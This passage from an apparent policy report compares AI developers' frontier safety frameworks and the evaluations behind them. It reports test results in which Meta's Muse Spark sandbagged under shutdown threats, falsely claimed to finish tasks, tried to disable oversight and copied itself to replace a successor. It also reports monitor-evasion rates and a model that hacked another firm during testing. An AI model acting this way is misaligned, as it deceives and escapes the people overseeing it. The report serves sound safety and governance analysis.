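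The retreat is smaller than it sounds, because the 2025 rules already let Meta resume development of a critical model once it had identified adequate safeguards. Version 2 is somewhat stricter, since Meta must have defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate. Meta also lowered the threshold for a high rating. A model now needs only to "substantially contribute" to a scenario, meaning that it is a material factor in it. The text became weaker on access, because Meta used to restrict a critical model to a small number of experts and now promises only "heightened access controls".

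Meta now gives internal use more attention than before. It writes that weapons and cyber risks are more likely to arise once outsiders have a model, but that loss of control may be about equally likely under any kind of deployment, including use by Meta's own staff. It promises to regularly assess catastrophic risk from internal use. It also plans to publish a description of how its models should behave, including accepting shutdown and not seeking power by coercion, and to test whether they behave that way.

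### What Meta left for further research

Meta lists two more failures of control that it considers potentially catastrophic but can't yet test well enough to set thresholds for. In one, people lose the ability to oversee AI, either because its work exceeds what they can check or because they have relied on it so long that their skills have declined. In the other, a model that Meta can't contain might copy its weights elsewhere or acquire money and computing power to pursue its aims.

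Meta has thresholds for forms of evasion such as deceiving a test or a monitor, but has postponed setting any for a model that escapes containment. This is awkward because SB 53 covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and a model that copies itself out of the company is a clear example. The EU Code likewise names self-replication and power-seeking among the sources of the risk. Meta's existing thresholds partly address the gap, since a model would probably have to get past monitoring before it could escape.

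The research list also includes physical autonomy, which is the closest Meta comes to covering unsupervised harm outside cybersecurity. In the sample scenario, a human first directs a model to injure people or destroy infrastructure with machines such as drones, and the model then acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". SB 53 uses the same words to describe unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes.

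### Meta's stated reasons and the legal explanation

In a post of 8 April, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta attributes the new domain, loss of control, to technical progress. The company says that as models become more advanced, it evaluates how they perform with greater autonomy and whether the controls on them work. Meta's change log records only that the domain was added. Neither text credits a law, whereas Microsoft's change log credits three legal texts.

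The legal explanation is an inference, but the wording gives it a good deal of support. Besides the phrase about human oversight, several clauses in version 2 closely follow SB 53:

- A model counts as frontier AI if Meta trained it with at least 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. SB 53 uses the same figure.
- Meta will send "relevant authorities" a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, as SB 53 requires large developers to do.
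- Employees will be able to report, anonymously if they wish, a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" arising from catastrophic risk. California's protections for whistleblowers use nearly the same words.

Other parts of the framework seem to draw on the EU's Code of Practice. Meta promises to assess both the framework's adequacy and its own adherence to it at least every twelve months, and the Code also pairs these two assessments. Meta did not sign the Code, but using its vocabulary makes Meta's measures easier to compare with it.

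The timing also supports this, since Version 2 came out a little over three months after SB 53 took effect. During those months, Meta's public framework did not address loss of control, a risk the law names. This omission broke the law only if Meta already qualified as a large frontier developer and had not covered the risk in another document.

Both explanations are probably partly true. A company that was only copying SB 53 would have begun with models that escape or commit crimes, but Meta put escape on its research list. Meta may well have added the new domain because of the law and used its own analysis to decide what the domain should contain.

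### How Meta tested Muse Spark

Muse Spark was the first model for which Meta published results under the new framework. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, rates the model's risk of loss of control as moderate or lower. The table gives the main scores. Meta treats most of its thresholds as reference points that inform the rating but do not determine it.

| Test | What it measures | Muse Spark | Meta's threshold | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
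|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, hard subset | Software tasks that take a person over an hour | 42.9% | About 50% | Not given |
| MLE-bench | Winning a medal in machine-learning competitions | 15.8% | 60% | 18.6% to 52.0% |
| SHADE-Arena, no monitor | Completing both an assigned task and a hidden one | 36.2% | 60% | 1.2% to 41.3% |
| SHADE-Arena, with a monitor | The same, without detection | 8.8% | 60% | 0.8% to 9.2% |
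| MASK | Honesty under pressure | 89.1% | At least 40% | 44.1% to 90.3% |
| Agentic Misalignment | Harmful actions to reach a goal or avoid replacement | 47.7% | At most 50% | 0.0% to 51.4% |

On automated research, the rating seems well founded. Muse Spark had up to 24 hours for each machine-learning competition but on average stopped after about four. On a separate set of 20 research tasks, it beat the best published human result in five, and in two of those five it did so in fewer than half of its attempts. A model like that would not have outrun Meta's testing. (Meta suspects that two of the other models had memorised winning solutions to some competitions, so their MLE-bench scores may be too high.)

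The hidden-task tests also support the rating, mainly because Muse Spark often finished the hidden task and then abandoned its real assignment, which any supervisor would notice. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions, the rate of undetected success fell below 2%. However, few people who run a monitoring system would be content with the 60% threshold, since a model could evade the monitor in half of its attempts and Meta would still regard the monitoring as an effective constraint.

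Muse Spark did worst on Agentic Misalignment. It took harmful actions in 47.7% of the scenarios, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. This was just under the 50% limit that Meta had published that month, and neither document shows whether Meta chose the limit before or after it saw the score. The limit may not have applied, because Muse Spark was below the software checkpoint. Meta adds that the model could not act as an agent in its first product, the Meta AI assistant, so the score indicated a risk for future uses.

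### Whether Muse Spark hid its abilities

These results mean little if a model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Meta tested for sandbagging using questions on chemistry and biology.

When Meta told Muse Spark to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects but normally on general knowledge, its score on the dangerous subjects dropped by about 32 percentage points and its general score hardly changed. Telling the model that a monitor was watching increased the drop to about 37 points. Meta guesses that the model took the monitoring as pressure to follow its instructions. A gap this large appears to meet the framework's checkpoint for selective performance. Muse Spark did not meet the criterion for the next stage, because an automated monitor reading its reasoning caught more than 90% of its successful attempts to underperform, with false alarms in fewer than 5%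 of cases.

Meta then tested whether Muse Spark would sandbag without being told to. In ordinary tests of chemical and biological knowledge, the model almost never remarked that it might be in a test, doing so at most 2.1% of the time on any set of questions. Meta next put it under increasing pressure, ending with a warning that it would be shut down if it seemed too capable. Scores fell by up to about 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant on two of the six sets. The share of answers in which the model reasoned about concealing its abilities rose from 2.2% under low pressure to 15.2% under high pressure.

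These are small effects in contrived conditions, and Meta is probably right that the main results reflect the model's real abilities. Meta concedes that a sufficiently clever model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, a possibility that no test of behaviour can rule out.

Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark recognised alignment tests as tests more often than any model Apollo had examined before. The model took covert actions, meaning that it misrepresented or concealed information, in 8% of cases on average. The rate reached 30% on impossible coding tasks, which the model falsely claimed to have finished. When it had strong incentives to pursue a goal that conflicted with its developers' wishes, Muse Spark tried to disable oversight at what Meta calls significant rates, and it often copied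 itself to another server to replace its successor.

Meta gives these findings limited weight because the scenarios were simple and artificial, with no realistic monitoring. Apollo Research warned that the results were hard to interpret because the model often explained its honest behaviour by saying it was in a test. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its good scores are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Meta's follow-up found that awareness of being tested affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous abilities.

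Meta's public post was more confident than its report. In the post, Meta wrote that its evaluations "confirm" that Muse Spark lacks the autonomous ability needed to pose these risks. The report supports only the claim that the model's abilities were too limited for the scenarios Meta had chosen and that its tendencies were a reason to keep monitoring it.

### Later models and the August 2026 breach

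Meta has not changed the rating since. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* and *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the latter dated 9 July, both put the remaining risk at moderate or lower. The underlying scores moved a lot in both directions over those ten weeks.

Muse Spark 1.1 took harmful actions in 1.1% of Agentic Misalignment scenarios, down from 47.7%, and its honesty score rose to 95.7%. These improvements mattered because Meta was now offering the model to outside developers, who could connect it to tools and let it act on its own. But its score for situational awareness, the ability to work out and deal with the constraints of its setting, also rose, from 29.3% to 55.1%, and it passed two of four stealth challenges, where its predecessor had passed one. The model behaved better in tests but was also better equipped to evade control if it tried, so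 the rating depends more on its conduct than it did in April.

In early August, Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. According to Fortune (2026), Meta's testing partner, Irregular, had accidentally given the model internet access, and the model exploited a security flaw. OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted to similar incidents in the weeks before, and Anthropic's involved three organisations.

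Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote to Meta's chief executive that the model had planned and carried out the attack without specific instructions to do so. She called such conduct "malicious" and asked which other autonomous behaviours Meta expected, including copying weights and resisting shutdown. Irregular, by contrast, denied that there had been any "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", in a statement reported in The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026).

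Irregular's point has some merit. Someone had left the environment open, so the model did not break out of it, and nobody has reported that it resisted its operators. The breach is better described as unsupervised harm than as evasion. Meta had rated the cyber abilities of Muse Spark 1.1 as potentially high before safeguards, so in that sense it had identified the relevant danger under its framework. But the loss-of-control tests measure whether a model can deceive a test or a monitor, and a model that mistakes a stranger's computer for part of an exercise can attack it without deceiving either.

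Under SB 53, the breach would not count as a materialised catastrophic risk, since nothing suggests deaths or losses on the scale the law requires. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists loss of control that causes death or bodily injury among the critical safety incidents that developers must report to the state. This incident does not appear to have injured anyone, so it would not fall under that item.

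Meta's post *Muse Wonder* (12 October 2026) introduced a series more capable than Muse Spark and reported state-of-the-art performance on personal and professional agentic tasks. Meta's framework requires a new assessment for such a release, and the April scores are a poor guide to its results.

### What the other six developers measure

Google DeepMind's approach depends on two abilities, stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the company's misalignment level if it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, Google DeepMind can't rule out that the model is significantly undermining human control. Like Meta, Google DeepMind does not require proof of bad intentions. It called the level exploratory in September 2025 and added a lower, tracked level in April 2026.

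Meta borrowed its stealth and situational-awareness tests from Google DeepMind's researchers, which allows a rough comparison. In Meta's published July results, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed three of the four stealth challenges, more than any other model. This suggests that Google DeepMind's level is no longer remote. It doesn't establish whether Gemini has reached that level, because the company judges that with its own methods and takes safeguards into account.

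A model reaches the top loss-of-control tier in OpenAI's compliance framework only if it both outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and is too stealthy to monitor reliably. A very stealthy model of middling ability would not qualify. The tier's criteria also barely address unsupervised crime, which OpenAI includes in its definition of the risk. In OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework, AI self-improvement is the only related domain with thresholds. Long-range autonomy, self-replication and undermining safeguards are Research Categories, which have none.

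Anthropic pays more attention to the role a model is given. The high-stakes sabotage threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy covers cases where people rely heavily on AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and misaligned systems could use that access to do serious and lasting damage. The same model might therefore be below the threshold as a chatbot and above it once it helps to run Anthropic's own research. This approach seems to reflect how the harm would happen better than a test score does, though it is harder for an outsider to check. Anthropic's compliance framework also covers sabotage and loss of control.

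xAI relied on conduct alone in August 2025, when it required a dishonesty rate below one half on MASK. Meta's limit of 40% honesty looks looser still, if the two companies score the benchmark in the same way. Honesty is relevant, since a model that lies to its operators is hard to control. But a model can be perfectly frank and still do something disastrous, and one that recognises the test can pass it without being honest anywhere else.

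Microsoft treats loss of control and advanced autonomy as separate domains and applies its usual ratings and commitment to pause to each. Of the seven developers, it most clearly distinguishes a model that people can't control from one that can do a great deal by itself.

Amazon's February 2025 framework covers loss of control only indirectly, through a threshold for a model that could replace human researchers and automate the development of other dangerous models. The EU Code lists this capability as one source of loss of control. The threshold would not have caught what Apollo Research saw in Muse Spark, which tried to disable oversight when it had a strong enough reason, even though it was far from being able to replace a researcher. As a signatory of the Code, Amazon still has to assess loss of control, but it does not necessarily have to do so in public.

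### The seven developers on the coverage scale

In the table, automated research does not count as loss of control, because a model can evade its operators without being able to do research. For the same reason, OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds do not raise its level. If automated research did count, Amazon would be at the top level, because it won't release a model above its automated research threshold without adequate safeguards.

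| Developer | Coverage of loss of control | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Absent until April 2026; now threshold tied to safeguards and release decisions | Thresholds for defeating tests and monitors, with validated safeguards required before release; escape and the erosion of human oversight are only named |
| Microsoft | Threshold tied to safeguards and release decisions | Rating from low to critical since February 2026, with a commitment to pause |
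| OpenAI | At least threshold set in the compliance framework; named in the Preparedness Framework | Three mostly exploratory tiers, which OpenAI reviews when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk |
| Google DeepMind | At least threshold set | Exploratory level for stealth and situational awareness, with no criteria for accepting the risk in the September 2025 version |
| Anthropic | At least threshold set | Threshold for high-stakes sabotage; version 3 of the policy dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally |
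| xAI | At least threshold set | Limit on dishonesty in August 2025, not linked to particular safeguards; a fuller framework followed |
| Amazon | Absent from the public framework | Threshold for automated AI research only |

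## Weapons and cyberattack risks that frameworks cover only in part

All seven developers address weapons and cyberattack somewhere in their published policies, and the EU Code and California's SB 53 name both risks. But OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic set weapons thresholds in their main policies only for chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic's main policy has no threshold for cyberattack. SB 53 also describes a different kind of cyberattack than most developers do.

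### Chemical and biological weapons

In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level if it meaningfully helps a novice, defined as anyone with a basic technical background in the field, create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI compares this help with the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the Critical level if it helps experts create new threats or could make a biological threat without human help.

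Meta classifies the risk by the attacker's skill. It wants to prevent people of low or moderate skill from acquiring known weapons of medium impact, skilled groups from acquiring high-impact weapons, and well-resourced groups from developing biological weapons with new capabilities. Amazon's threshold covers only models that could guide someone without expertise. A model that saved a trained virologist two years of work but was useless to a beginner could reach OpenAI's or Meta's thresholds without reaching Amazon's.

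A company that sets a threshold commits itself to testing for it, and in biology this can involve a lot of work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a series of tests for each level. Astra scored 55.8% on 322 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, while an expert at the 80th percentile would score about 31%. It did worse than strong experts at correcting errors in published laboratory protocols. For the Critical level, OpenAI gave Astra four prediction tasks based on laboratory data, such as ranking how well three little-known bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals. Astra scored below OpenAI's provisional mark on all four.

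Meta also gives an example of the safeguards it would accept for a model above moderate risk. The model must refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests in a benchmark of dangerous biology requests, and at least 40% when testers use typical tricks to get around its training. A model could therefore respond unsafely to up to 60% of the requests that use these tricks and still meet this criterion. Meta says it may raise the figures where the risk is greater.

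### The missing radiological and nuclear thresholds

SB 53 and the EU Code name all four types of CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risk. OpenAI tracked all four in 2023, but in April 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological threats to a Research Category. Meta lists nuclear and radiological threats among the risks it can't yet test well enough to cover. Anthropic's 2025 policy had thresholds for CBRN weapons as a whole, but version 3 of the policy covers only chemical and biological weapons.

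The upper two CBRN tiers in OpenAI's compliance framework also cover only biological and chemical threats, so a model would not reach either tier by being able to guide a group through building a nuclear device. Such a model would not fit the lowest tier either, because that tier describes minimal or minor help.

OpenAI gives nearly the same reasons in both frameworks. Making a working nuclear weapon requires extensive, classified knowledge, as well as fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion), specialised equipment and ballistics. OpenAI argues that the resources and legal controls involved prevent anyone from fully studying nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

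The point about material is strong for terrorist groups, since advice alone can't supply plutonium. It is weaker for a government that already has reactors or enrichment plants and lacks only design expertise. The legal definitions don't exclude help to governments, and OpenAI's own Research Category includes significantly accelerating the development of a nuclear threat.

Because weapons information is classified, the danger is easy to overestimate or underestimate. A model probably learned few weapons secrets from public text, but one that is very good at physics might work some out, and a company without security clearance couldn't tell whether the answers were right. That is a good reason to let government specialists do the testing. Meta accepts that assessing some catastrophic risks will necessarily involve government officials, and OpenAI plans to consult US national security agencies.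 Neither company explains why it couldn't set a threshold now and let officials judge whether a model had reached it.

OpenAI has written most of a threshold for radiological and nuclear threats. Its Research Category describes a model that could "meaningfully counterfactually enable" the creation of a radiological threat, or significantly speed up the creation of a nuclear one, while remaining undetected. The potential response is to heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government. To complete the threshold, OpenAI would need to promise to test models for this ability before release and to withhold any model that has it until safeguards are adequate.

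OpenAI's reasons apply least well to radiological weapons. A "dirty bomb" uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, which could come from a hospital or an industrial site. It needs no fissile material or secret design. OpenAI acknowledges that radiological weapons are distinct from nuclear ones, but says only that its nuclear work informs its work on them and that it will prioritize nuclear risks, which are probably much more severe. A dirty bomb might well kill too few people to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but it could cause more than $1 billion in damage if it contaminated a city centre, which would meet the threshold in SB 53.

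None of this necessarily breaks the rules. The EU Code requires measurable tiers for CBRN as one risk and does not clearly require separate tiers for each type of weapon. SB 53 lets a developer choose its own thresholds. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about building weapons and measures how often they do. Those tests reduce the practical gap, but they can't show how much a model would help someone who got around its refusals.

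Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google DeepMind covers models that help develop, prepare or carry out a threat of any of the four types, and Amazon applies its test about coaching a non-expert to all four. These companies face the same secrecy as OpenAI, and a single threshold for CBRN weapons doesn't prove that they test nuclear abilities properly. OpenAI may just be more open about what it can measure.

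The broader threshold is still worth having. If government scientists told Amazon that its new model could guide a layperson through making a radiological weapon, Amazon's framework would already require it to keep the model from the public until the safeguards were adequate. If OpenAI received the same warning about one of its models, it would have to decide then what to do, with a release date approaching.

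xAI's position is less clear. The limit on dangerous knowledge that it set in August 2025 concerned biology and chemistry, and it has since published a fuller framework.

### Who gets help with a cyberattack, and against whom

The developers' cyber thresholds differ in the attacker they assume, the work the model does and the strength of the target's defences.

| Text | Who gets help | What the model does | Targets |
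|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Malicious actors | Enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Any, including critical infrastructure |
| SB 53 | Nobody, since the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Carries out a cyberattack | Any, if a single incident could cause the harm the law requires |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone; the compliance framework specifies small organisations | Automates whole attacks, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Reasonably well-protected systems, for whole attacks |
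| OpenAI, Critical | Nobody needs to guide the model | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Many well-protected critical systems, or well-protected targets generally |
| Meta, first outcome | Attackers of high or low skill | Makes a damaging break-in much cheaper or faster | Organisations with security typical of their kind |
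| Meta, second outcome | Attackers of high or low skill | Finds and exploits flaws that would take an expert team a month or more to find | Popular software in current use |
| Amazon | A moderately skilled attacker | Finds valuable new flaws and automates their exploitation | No particular target |
| Google DeepMind, definition of the domain | People who misuse a model | Assists in developing, preparing or carrying out an attack | No particular target |

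Microsoft applies its usual ratings to offensive cyber operations.

Whether a model meets a cyberattack threshold depends heavily on the target the threshold assumes. Many hospitals and town councils run old software, so a model could do them serious harm long before it could break into a well-defended bank. Meta's 2025 framework concerned break-ins at well-protected companies, but its 2026 version refers to security typical for the kind of organisation attacked, so weaker models could meet the threshold. OpenAI's Critical level, at the other extreme, requires success against many well-defended targets.

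Meta also explains its tests in the most detail. It starts with simple hacking puzzles that have one target and few defences, and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves at least 75% of the puzzles in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high risk and won't proceed with the planned deployment until it has run harder tests. The high rating stands if, for example, the model gets through a realistic corporate network of several machines, from first access to final objective, without setting off a standard alarm.

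### Why Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate. Anthropic's reasons were that such abilities might need stronger safeguards, but neither the right threshold nor the right safeguards were clear yet. The company also wanted to ask experts how models could help defenders as well as attackers, and was considering limiting the most advanced cyber abilities to some customers.

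The second reason is serious because defenders and attackers both need the skill of finding flaws, so a rule withholding every model with that skill would hurt defenders. But a threshold can lead to restricted access instead of a ban. OpenAI rated Astra at its highest cyber level and then limited the advanced features to selected users, much as Anthropic had proposed.

The first reason has become less convincing. OpenAI wrote two cyber thresholds in April 2025, a month before Anthropic published that version of its policy, and has since used both. They are imprecise, but so are the biological thresholds that Anthropic adopted. The gap is smaller in practice than it appears, since Anthropic assesses cyber offence under its compliance framework, and the EU Code requires measurable tiers for that risk.

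### A criminal group that directs every step

A hypothetical case shows the difference between a model that helps an attacker and one that acts alone. Five criminals with moderate hacking skills want to extort money from a chain of hospitals. They ask a model to examine the hospitals' software, and it finds a previously unknown flaw. One of them reads the result and tells the model to write code that exploits the flaw. The group then picks the hospitals, approves each intrusion and sends the ransom demands. The attack shuts down forty hospitals and costs $1.2 billion.

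This counts as cyber offence under the EU Code because the model made a sophisticated attack on critical infrastructure easier for malicious people. The fact that they supervised the model does not change the classification.

The case meets SB 53's threshold for financial loss but probably falls outside its list of conduct. The law covers a cyberattack only if it occurs with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and these criminals provided all three. The same condition applies to extortion and theft. The model also did not evade its user's control, because it did what the user wanted.

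A regulator could reply that supervision by criminals isn't "meaningful" oversight, since the purpose of oversight is to prevent harm. That reading would suit the law's aims but stretch its words, which concern whether people supervised the model, not whether they had good intentions. Unless a court adopts that reading, the definition oddly excludes this attack because the criminals supervised the model. The attack would have counted if they had given the model a list of hospitals and left it to work unsupervised. New York's RAISE Act uses the same concept and will have the same problem when it takes effect in January.

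OpenAI's High threshold fits the case well because the model automated the discovery and exploitation of a useful flaw. The attack alone wouldn't show that the model had reached the Critical threshold, which requires it to work without human intervention. But OpenAI's thresholds concern what a model can do, so the company would have to find out whether the model could have done the same work without the criminals.

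Meta's first outcome also fits if the model made the attack much cheaper or faster. Meta gives ransom as an example of an attacker's goal. Its sample test for a high rating is less suitable, because the model must complete a whole attack alone. A model that was excellent at each step but needed a person to choose the next one might fail. Meta partly addresses this by also testing whether a model can automate any single step that currently holds attackers back.

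Amazon's threshold covers moderately skilled attackers who find new flaws, so it fits these criminals. It would fit less well if the model had used a known flaw that the hospitals had failed to fix, though the harm to patients would be the same. For Google DeepMind and Microsoft, the case clearly belongs in the cyber domain, and the outcome would depend on how much the model had helped the attackers. Anthropic would handle it under its compliance framework, and xAI under malicious use.

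A developer that tests only for the risk named in California's law could therefore miss the most familiar kind of cybercrime. Most of the seven developers cover it anyway, either because they signed the EU Code or because they were considering human attackers before that law passed.

### OpenAI's finding on Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests.

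The Preparedness Framework had two rules for Critical cyber ability, and they differed somewhat. Under the entry for that ability, OpenAI had to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The main text required additional safeguards during development for any model that had reached Critical or that OpenAI expected to reach it, which implied that development could continue once those safeguards existed. OpenAI had not written the Critical standard when it published the framework, a weakness that *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised in 2025.

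OpenAI paused only the internal Astra activities that didn't meet its new security requirements, and moved other work into isolated environments with restricted access to networks and tools. It also began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

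By 18 August, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. According to OpenAI, the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face breach, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later.

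Whether this satisfied the halt rule depends on what counts as specifying a standard. OpenAI could argue that the August controls were the standard, and that it had stopped whatever didn't meet them. In addition, the rule applies to a model that has reached Critical, and until 1 September OpenAI had said only that Astra might have. The argument is plausible, but it makes the rule much weaker than "halt" suggests, because OpenAI wrote the standard while developing the model and then judged its own compliance. In late September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework to codify its safety practices for training.

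The evidence that Astra had reached the Critical level was strong but not complete. In OpenAI's main test, experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a web browser's protections, but the experts later found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected operating system and used one to gain full control within 12 hours.

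Irregular, the security company that also tests Meta's models, ran its own trials. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the system card reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and that Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a company that wanted an easier release could have used these results to argue for a High rating. OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation, which was right because Astra had just broken into a current browser by itself.

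Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had to guard against both people misusing the model and the model attacking something on its own. Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests in tests designed to trick it, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. However, when testers told it to, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitoring, which is one of the main safeguards. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

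OpenAI has since released a specialised version, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model developed working exploits for 948 known Linux flaws, more than five times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. In practice, then, a Critical rating at OpenAI now leads to heavier safeguards and restricted access instead of a halt.

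### The seven developers on the coverage scale

In the table, "top level" means a threshold tied to safeguards and release decisions.

| Developer | Chemical and biological | Radiological and nuclear | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least threshold set; version 3 dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally | At least named in the compliance framework; no threshold in the main policy | At least named in the compliance framework; no threshold in the main policy |
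| OpenAI | Top level | Named, as a Research Category | Top level |
| Google DeepMind | Top level | Top level, within CBRN | Top level |
| Meta | Top level | Named, as an emerging risk | Top level |
| xAI | At least threshold set, from August 2025 | Uncertain | At least named |
| Microsoft | Top level | Top level, within CBRN | Top level |
| Amazon | Top level, for help to non-experts | Top level, within CBRN and for help to non-experts | Top level |

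## Severity definitions and the duty to look for further risks

A framework could name every risk in the EU Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act and still differ from them. It could apply only to much larger disasters than the state laws cover, as OpenAI's voluntary framework does. It could also cover only the named risks, although the EU Code requires signatories to look for others.

### How large a harm has to be

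AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, contains California's figures, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains New York's. The figures differ between OpenAI's two frameworks.

| Text | People | Money | In a single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Yes |
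| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Yes |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion in property damage or losses | Yes |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Not specified |
| EU Code | No number | No number | No such condition |

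Both states began with a higher casualty threshold. An earlier draft of SB 53 set it at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (December 2025) gave New York's threshold as 100 or more deaths. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. That version uses California's definition.

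The kind of loss matters as well as the amount. Under New York's act, a fall in the value of equity does not count as a loss of property, so a model that set off a stock market panic would not reach the $1 billion threshold through falling share prices alone. The Preparedness Framework counts economic damage of any kind. If a model's error closed a port and cost businesses $3 billion in sales without breaking anything, the loss would clearly be economic damage but might not be damage to property.

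OpenAI's voluntary figures are at least 40 times the states' for people and 200 times for money, if "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get proportionate attention, and that its other safety measures address many lesser harms. OpenAI acknowledges in its compliance framework that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

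OpenAI uses the high bar to choose which capabilities to track, so the bar does less harm than the figures suggest. Once OpenAI tracks a capability, a model that reaches the threshold needs safeguards whether an attack would be likely to kill fifty people or fifty thousand. The bar matters most for domains where the worst plausible disaster would kill a few hundred people. Such a disaster could qualify as catastrophic under state law, but OpenAI's voluntary criteria would give the company no reason to track the capability behind it.

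A smaller discrepancy is that the compliance framework mentions deaths but not serious injuries, so an explosion that killed 20 people and seriously injured 300 would meet California's figure but not OpenAI's. OpenAI could easily have copied the whole definition, but the omission probably makes no legal difference, because OpenAI presents the figure as one example of severe harm and separately says that the framework covers catastrophic risks under SB 53.

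The EU Code sets no fixed figure for severity and leaves signatories to estimate it themselves. A company therefore can't dismiss a risk just because it would kill too few people, but two companies' estimates are hard to compare. According to Zacherl's edition, a signatory must report even a single death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, though this reporting rule does not define systemic risk.

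### An incident with 200 deaths and $3 billion of damage

Suppose a small group with little training gets expert-level help from a model, makes a nerve agent and releases it in a railway station. The attack kills 200 people and causes $3 billion in property damage.

Suppose instead that an electricity company lets a model balance its grid. During a heatwave the model makes a series of bad decisions, and a whole region loses power for four days. Again 200 people die, and ruined equipment and spoiled stock cost $3 billion. Nobody attacked the grid, and the operators could have switched the model off at any time.

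| Text | Chemical attack | Grid failure |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Covered | Not covered, because the model did nothing on the statute's list |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Covered | Not covered, for the same reason |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Covered, under CBRN | Large enough, but none of the four risk categories clearly fits |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Too small to be "severe harm", but OpenAI tracks the capability anyway | Too small, and outside the Tracked Categories |
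| EU Code | Covered, as a specified risk | Covered only if the signatory's own search identifies the risk |

The chemical attack easily exceeds the figures in the state laws, and helping to create a chemical weapon is among the conduct they list. The attack would fall outside the state definitions only if an exclusion applied, for example because the group could have found substantially the same instructions in a textbook. Under the Preparedness Framework, the attack would count as severe harm if it had also gravely injured 2,000 more people. Even without those injuries, a model that can give novices this kind of help reaches OpenAI's High threshold and needs safeguards before release.

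The grid failure kills just as many people, but the state laws do not cover it. An honest mistake is not murder, assault or any other crime they list, and the model did not evade anyone's control. California's duty to report critical safety incidents would probably not apply for the same reasons. If the blackout happened in Europe, a signatory of the EU Code would have to report the deaths to the AI Office. Signatories must also look for further risks, drawing on examples that include "major accidents" and risks to critical infrastructure.

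### How the EU Code's search works

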